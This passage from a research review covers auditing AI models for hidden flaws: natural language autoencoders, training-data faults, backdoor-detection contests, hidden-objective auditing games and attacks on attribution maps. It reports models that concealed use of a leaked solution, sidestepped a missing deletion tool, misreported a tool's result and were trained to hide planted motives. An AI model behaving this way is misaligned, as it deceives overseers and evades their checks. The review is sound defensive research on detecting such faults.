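Steps 2 and 3 train both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In early experiments without this training, some verbalizers ended up producing garbled text even though the reconstructions improved.

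The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. If the average squared distance from an activation is 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to its reconstruction, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions carry much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

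This training does not reward a description for being true. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor had not developed a private code. Invented details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a source that did not appear in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

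Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, gives the example of a Russian reply to a distressed person who wrote at 3 a.m. that their mother was sleeping in the next room and that they were drinking vodka.

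The verbalizer (called an activation oracle in the card) produced references to Russian before the word "vodka", which is an obvious cue. Its description at "next" included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". Its description at "sitting" was of a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian.

A verbalizer is a language model, so it could have guessed this instead of reading it from the activation. Anthropic checked with a sparse autoencoder, whose much simpler calculation leaves less scope for guessing. A feature for Russia also became active at "next". Researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

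They also examined five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

These results led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the fine-tuning examples. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model could predict the answer's language only from traces of the original language in the English. It would learn to look for such traces, and might then find them in prompts that nobody had translated. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

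The February card does not attribute the behaviour to the data. That explanation first appears in the May paper on NLAs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the data caused the behaviour. The paper makes the more cautious claim that the data supported the hypothesis. It doesn't say how many faulty examples there were, or whether the behaviour stopped when Anthropic removed them and retrained the model, which would test the hypothesis directly.

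A simpler search might have found the same fault. A developer who saw Russian answers to English prompts could have run a language detector over the training data and listed every example whose prompt and answer were in different languages. A person could then have removed the legitimate translation requests from the list. The descriptions added a more specific clue, that the model was treating the prompts as translations, which helps explain why it switched languages only sometimes.

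### Answer thrashing

While reviewing Opus 4.6's training transcripts, Anthropic found cases where the model worked out one answer but kept writing another. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but wrote 48. It repeatedly corrected the mistake and then wrote 48 again, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

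A wrong label explains this example. The correct answer is 24, but the recorded answer was 48. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, the model therefore earned more for answering 48. Anthropic reports that thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels.

To investigate how the label had this effect, researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each feature contributed to an output. They traced the written "48" to a feature for saying 48 that was already active while the model was processing the question. A verbalizer's description of one word in the question also gave 48 as the standard answer. The model had therefore probably memorised the answer rather than miscalculated it. Someone still had to solve the problem correctly to know that the label was wrong.

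Anthropic revised its general explanation of thrashing in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on things like variable names in code, where there was no answer to mislabel, and Anthropic suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. An episode of thrashing is therefore a good reason to check a label but doesn't show that the label is wrong. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6.

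A developer could find many of these episodes without looking inside the model, by searching its written reasoning for complaints about the thrashing. The features that Anthropic linked to thrashing would work less well. One of them, for panic and anxiety, was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many that showed no sign of distress.

A similar conflict appeared when testers gave Opus 4.6 a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An attribution graph indicated that the model had calculated 491 while processing the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's output. Features related to deception were also active, which suggested that the model might be misleading the user on purpose, but they became active only after it had given the answer.

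### Broken training tasks

Anthropic also monitors features during training to find episodes worth reviewing. In Opus 4.6, features that represent being tested were active for relevant reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from tasks that seemed broken, including one with a database that nobody had set up and another that required proving a theorem the model had found to be false. The model usually wrote that it might be in a test, so a text search would probably have found most of these transcripts too.

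For Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature was unusually active, had Claude group and filter them, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic was concerned that training on this episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

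By June, Anthropic was running linear probes on every transcript for most of the later training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the project's saved history contained the finished solution. The model used the solution and didn't say so in its final report. The find was partly luck, since boredom has no obvious connection with a leaked answer. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems the probes exposed. It also used NLAs to examine flagged transcripts, but warns that the descriptions they produce are not reliable evidence on their own.

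### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and its use grew with later models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers traced the habit to training. The company did not report inspecting the models' internal features.

They first checked which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

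OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words. As the model mentioned the creatures more often under that personality, its mentions of them without the personality rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that later training reused some of the model's own answers and reinforced the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

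OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

Bhalla and colleagues tested repairs on a goblin habit they had planted, whereas this one arose by accident. Usage records, reward scores and word searches were enough to trace it, partly because it had a distinctive vocabulary. A tendency to treat English prompts as translations cannot be traced by counting a single word, although the answers in Russian were just as visible.

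### Cylance's antivirus model

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that the product gave too much weight to one kind of file content. Adding that content to a malicious program could make the product classify it as harmless. The two researchers had studied how the product extracted features from a file and how much those features affected the file's score. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week.

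Accounts differed on how serious the weakness was. The CERT Coordination Center's public security notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), puts the reported success rate at about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in the company's own tests. According to the notice, an attacker would need little effort in either case. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the problem but denied that the attack was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

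Within days, the company fixed its cloud service and began to update customers' computers. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the company then asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the new version with the original technique and others. The product detected every altered file, but the announcement doesn't give the number of files.

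The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. It based this on attacks against image classifiers, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether program files are as easy to manipulate. It advised customers to use other kinds of protection too. Ashkenazy also thought a lasting repair would require choosing different features and retraining the model.

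None of these accounts attributes the weakness to a fault in the training data. According to the notice, Cylance had made unusual design choices so that the product could recognise trusted files, and these choices may have contributed to the weakness.

### Unreported investigations

Skylight Cyber published its findings without Cylance's approval, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of their own investigations to describe. Companies have little reason to report that they examined a model's features and found nothing useful. Anthropic does report one partial failure, with Mythos Preview. Its researchers traced some of the model's overly aggressive actions to training data that had rewarded those actions, but had difficulty linking changes during training to more general internal mechanisms.

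Nobody can calculate how often inspecting a commercial model leads to a real fault without also counting the inspections that find nothing. Tests with planted faults make that count possible. In one test with a planted motive, Anthropic reports success in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with less than 3% without them.

It is also unclear whether inspection saved time, because none of these companies reports a comparison with investigators who had the same transcripts and training data but could not look inside the model.

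## Tests with planted flaws

Researchers who plant flaws themselves know what there is to find, so they can count the flaws an audit misses as well as those it finds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents such tests as a way to check whether an audit caught everything.

A good test also includes a baseline without the tool and a model without the flaw. The baseline shows how often people find the flaw from the model's answers alone or by guessing. The unflawed model shows whether the tool makes people distrust every model, which would give it a perfect success rate on flawed ones. Many published tests lack one or the other.

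### Wolves, huskies and dog breeds

One of the best-known tests comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers and fits a simple model to them. The simple model's weights show which parts of the input mattered.

The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the ten were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished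 wolves from huskies, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway on a second look at the photographs. The students judged only the flawed classifier, so the test can't show whether the explanations would also have made them distrust a sound one. The cue was also easy to spot, since 12 students had suspected it from the classifier's answers alone.

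Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test with a natural flaw. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism relied on things like names and message headers. It scored 94.0% on its own test set but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained without many of those words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People recruited online compared explanations from both classifiers and were generally good at choosing the one that would do better in practice. Choosing by test-set score would have picked the wrong one. LIME's explanations helped more than those from a simpler method that removed words until the classifier's answer changed, but the simpler method also worked.

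A developer usually has only one model to judge. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's answers and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

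| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, overwhelmingly because its answers were wrong. They rejected a model with a scrambled top layer and one tested on breeds it had never seen for the same reason. The maps influenced their decisions more when the model relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model.

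All participants saw maps, so the study doesn't measure how much the maps added to the answers. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people can check a dog's breed for themselves, and might rely more on maps in a subject they know nothing about.

The maps were poor indicators of label errors even when no person had to interpret them. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs, then compared maps for the same photograph from one model trained with its correct label and another trained with the wrong one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99.

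### Cues that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who didn't know what to look for, whereas the snow in the husky test was in plain view. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of images in three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if this changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

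Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained one, but they often did so for sound models too. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Depending on the attribution method, average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no clear warning on images without the cue. This fits the earlier horse example, where a missing tag got a score of 0.

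They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation or, as a control, only the model's answers. TCAV, one of the three, measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

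| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, people were inclined to recommend the faulty model. With explanations but no warning, they were undecided, and only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown. The drop in the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 suggests that explanations made people somewhat more careful, but influence functions lowered the sound model's rating by just as much.

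People may miss flaws because they have trouble reading the explanations. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each of three planted cues on simple artificial images. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty, and tested it on models it had not seen. Attribution maps and influential training examples contained a good deal of information about the fault, often in forms a person would not notice. The classifier did best on images of the affected class without the cue, where people have the least visible evidence of the fault.

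This doesn't yet help a developer much, because the classifier learned from 140 models, half of which had the cue it then had to detect. Nobody could assemble such a collection for an unknown cue.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor makes a stricter test, because a person who looks through ordinary photographs may never see the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

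| Kind of trigger | Example | How often each trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image (4) | A smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image (4) | Jaguar-like texture makes the answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph (4) | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers altered about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style, and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 for each natural object. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

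The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained a patch trigger, which gave the methods an unrealistic advantage. They measured how well each attribution map matched the patch's location. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp outlines without using the model. Occlusion, which blanks out one area at a time, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector on both networks they tried. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion suits a medium-sized patch, but the researchers warn that it can work poorly for very small or large features and for sets of features.

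The main test used tools that don't need an image with the trigger. They generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer, or search for natural pictures that do so, in the hope that the results will resemble the trigger. The researchers showed people ten pictures per backdoor and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. They tested nine tools and a combination of all nine, with 100 different participants for each.

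People using the best single tool scored 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Combining tools gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool generally worked for the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, an overall score of 49% would mean about 67% on the other eight triggers.

Three of the best tools were SNAFUE and two versions of the image-generator patches that Casper had helped develop. The study introduced two of these three. A multiple-choice question is also much easier than a developer's task, since developers don't have a list that includes the right answer.

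*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that removed that help for part of the test. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four secret triggers by any means. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked only 18% to 40% of the time. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a modified patch generator. Its entry and another, TextCAVs, identified all four secret triggers. Two more entries identified three, and one that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. The style triggers remained very hard to identify.

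TextCAVs converts words into directions in the network's activations and ranks them by how strongly they affect a class. It automatically flags words as suspicious if they affect the backdoored network more than a clean one trained on ImageNet. Yun's method also used differences between backdoored and clean networks. The two most successful entries therefore relied on a clean network for comparison, which may not exist for a natural flaw, because another network trained on the same faulty photographs would probably have the flaw too.

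Results were worse for language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reviews a 2023 competition in which entrants received the output that a backdoor produced and had to recover the text that triggered it. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Randomly sampling sentences similar to the example triggers did about as well. Entrants also kept finding triggers that nobody had planted but that produced the same output. These are just as useful to an attacker, but they counted as failures in the scoring.

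### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a motive in a language model rather than a backdoor, which connects one trigger to one answer. They used invented research documents to teach the model that reward models, which score responses during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on preferences that training had not rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

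Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered the hidden aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, data searches and conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much any single tool contributed. People also can't play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first time.

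Later researchers replaced the teams with AI auditors, which can start each attempt afresh. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden motive. They varied whether the auditor could use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), SAEs or a search of the training data. An attempt succeeded if the auditor's final report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented faults in reward models.

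The success rates mentioned earlier, 12% to 15% with NLAs and less than 3% without them, come from this test. They apply to auditors who had no access to the training data, and the lower rate holds even for those with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then found activation descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases.

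If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 72% to 80% with NLAs and at most 26% without. But the developer would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

Several choices helped the NLAs. The researchers placed them at a layer where earlier work on the same kind of model had found features for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules gave it too little. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

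NLAs helped the auditor explain the odd habits but did not significantly increase the number found. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help with either task, because they had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

Access to data mattered even more in one condition, where auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often found the documents almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

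### Many models, many tools

A test with only one planted motive may happen to suit one tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The more effective method also penalised confessions directly.

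Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
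| User messages predicted by the model, from a helper's prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model must continue, written by a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone.

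Five tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and were less strongly trained not to confess. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations. On models more strongly trained not to confess, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the auditor worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models.

Some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. The auditor used the tool too little, could not separate useful results from noise, or did not turn what it saw into a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues had seen something similar in people, who noticed that a map highlighted the background but recommended the model anyway. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overstate how much it will help its users.

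### How the planting changes the result

AuditBench's models were easier or harder to audit depending on how the researchers had trained them, possibly because some training methods made the planted behaviour stronger. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by matching the behaviour's strength across training methods. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study it.

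They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed a given quirk about equally often when a prompt called for it. In most cases, the rate was within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh, which they consider more realistic, worked it into the preference data for an ordinary stage of DPO training. They made 61 models in all.

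They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on answers from models that already had a quirk. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, to prevent the teacher from passing on hidden signals that only a related model could pick up.

One of their tests used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles examined how the altered model's activations differed from the original's on prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator that had not been told about the quirk tried to name it. The table gives average success rates.

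| How the model got the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk built into ordinary DPO | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Models that behaved almost alike could therefore be very easy or very hard to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the usual training data leaves traces that a tool can detect. A student model learns from its teacher model's ordinary answers, which may not carry those traces. If so, a high score on a standard benchmark may partly measure how well a tool recognises artificial training data.

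No simple correction accounts for the differences. Earlier work found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made a quirk harder to detect. In eight comparisons here, mixing substantially lowered the oracles' success twice, raised it twice and barely changed it four times. The ranking of training methods also varied with the quirk, the tool and the original model. For the one quirk the researchers checked, changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences are unlikely to be random variation between training runs.

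The models had about a billion parameters, and the quirks were far simpler than deception or a hidden motive. Larger models might give different results, but the study is still good evidence against relying on any test in which all the flaws are planted the same way.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A success rate of 58% on AuditBench does not mean that an audit would find 58% of natural flaws, because the 14 behaviours aren't a random sample of the things that go wrong in training. The figure also depends on how the behaviours were planted.

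Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. The auditor also knows there is a flaw to find, and often has a clean copy of the model for comparison, which gave Szablewski and colleagues their best results. A developer can sometimes compare a model with an earlier version, as Bhalla and colleagues did with versions from before and after preference training, but an outsider usually can't.

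In other ways, planted flaws are harder to find. Researchers trained AuditBench's models not to confess, while nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its habit of mentioning goblins. A backdoor trigger may occur in one training image in 3,000, whereas the copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Nobody knows how much these differences offset each other, so we can't use the rate at which a method finds planted flaws to calculate its rate for natural ones.

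Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are flawed, and a tool flags 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 30 models and wrongly flag 190, so only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

Comparisons between tools carry over better than the rates do, provided they hold for several ways of planting a flaw. The finding that SAEs trained on general text add little for auditors of language models has held so far in studies by Fraser-Taliente, Sheshadri and Szablewski and their colleagues, which used different models and flaws. Yet SAEs did help Bricken and colleagues find the academic formatting cue, and Bhalla and colleagues find the fish stories. Both teams had the training data and could look up the examples behind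 a suspicious feature. The planted tests that withheld the data are therefore weak evidence of how well SAEs find faults in a dataset.

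## Experiments in which explanations mislead

An audit can fail because people misread a good explanation, as some participants in the dog-breed studies did, or because the explanation is wrong. Some methods mislead people by accident because they produce much the same map whatever the model has learned. In other cases, someone has altered the input or the model to make the explanation look harmless.

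### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if random numbers replace the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using a large ImageNet classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals.

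When the researchers randomised layers of the network, maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark the regions that favour a class. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

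With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, were soon unrelated to the original ones. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, and a photograph of a bird multiplied by random numbers is noisy but still shows the bird.

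In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them, which is possible only by memorising the labels. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still highlighted most of the digit. A developer could easily conclude from this map that the network recognised the digit's shape, although the network did no better than guessing on new images.

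A method that fails these tests is of little use for finding spurious cues or label errors, because it produces nearly the same map for a good network and a useless one. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it highlights the right pixels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the test images. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. The plain gradient also passed. When an image contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector may both highlight it, so the original test can't easily distinguish them.

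Images that researchers optimise to activate a neuron can also mislead, because a network may process them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if such an image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same intermediate neurons as a photograph of a cat. In ordinary networks, the two kinds of image activated largely different neurons. The icons in the activation atlases are optimised images too, so the icon that suggested pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale is weaker evidence than the test itself, in which the network changed its label to "shark".

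### The dispute over attention weights

People often highlight the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. For film reviews, the ranking of words by attention correlated at only 0.37 with the ranking by gradient, and at about 0.3 with the ranking by the effect of leaving each word out. For online posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with the gradient ranking was about 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed better with each other than with the attention ranking.

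"Attention is not Explanation" changed a model's attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Another set of weights emphasised "was" and gave the same answer, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. For many texts, the paper found weights that differed from the originals about as much as possible yet hardly changed the answer.

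The arithmetic shows how this can happen. In a simple classifier of this kind, the score for a text is

score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where αₜ is the attention weight of word t, the weights add up to 1, and sₜ is the score the text would get if all the attention went to word t. If every sₜ lies between −4.7 and −4.5, any choice of weights gives a probability of about 0.01. The values can be this close because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into its numbers for each word, which Jain and Wallace suspect is the source of the trouble. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention matched the gradient much better, with a correlation of about 0.65 for film reviews. Changing the weights also mattered more when a hospital record indicated diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

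Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that some of these models barely needed attention. When they gave every word in a news article the same weight, the F1 score (1 for a perfect classifier) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. We should therefore expect changing the weights of such a model to make little difference.

They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained complete models to give the same answers as the originals but with different attention. This worked, which supports Jain and Wallace, although the weights generally couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had without changing the answers.

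Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler model that considers every word on its own. Weights that mark important words should help this model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
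| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the adversarial ones on three of the four datasets, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding that a large weight doesn't prove a word decided the answer. Attention can suggest which words to test, but a developer still has to change those words and check whether the model's answer changes. Neither team tested transformers, which usually have many layers of attention.

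### Attacks through the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that changes to an image too small for people to see could greatly change the attribution map while leaving the network's prediction the same. A toy model with the score S = x₁x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁), shows why this is possible. Moving the input from (1.0, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) leaves the score at 0.9, but the larger gradient switches from x₂ to x₁. The attack could not work on a plain weighted sum, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

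"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested three attribution methods, which map how much each pixel matters to a model's prediction, on 512 ImageNet photographs. Targeted changes to the photographs disturbed the maps far more than random noise of the same size, but the noise also had a large effect. When it changed each pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. In one targeted example, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

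Influence scores were also easy to change. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack. For one sunflower image, the most influential images changed from similar yellow flowers to pink and red roses, although the classifier became more confident that the image showed a sunflower. A developer who relied on these scores to trace a mistake would check the wrong training images.

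Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the methods still worked. Each map correctly described the network's sensitivity at the altered image, and the maps changed because the network behaved very differently at two nearly identical inputs.

Their attack requires the network's weights, but the one in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only a model's predictions and explanations. With a vision transformer, one moderate setting of the EXIAA attack changed the gradient maps by 75%, compared with 41% for random noise, and changed the model's confidence by less than 2 percentage points. The gap was smaller with ResNet-18, where the attack changed the maps by 61% and noise by 52%. With another attribution method, noise sometimes changed the ResNet-18 maps more than the attack did. The attack disrupts a map but does not control what it highlights.

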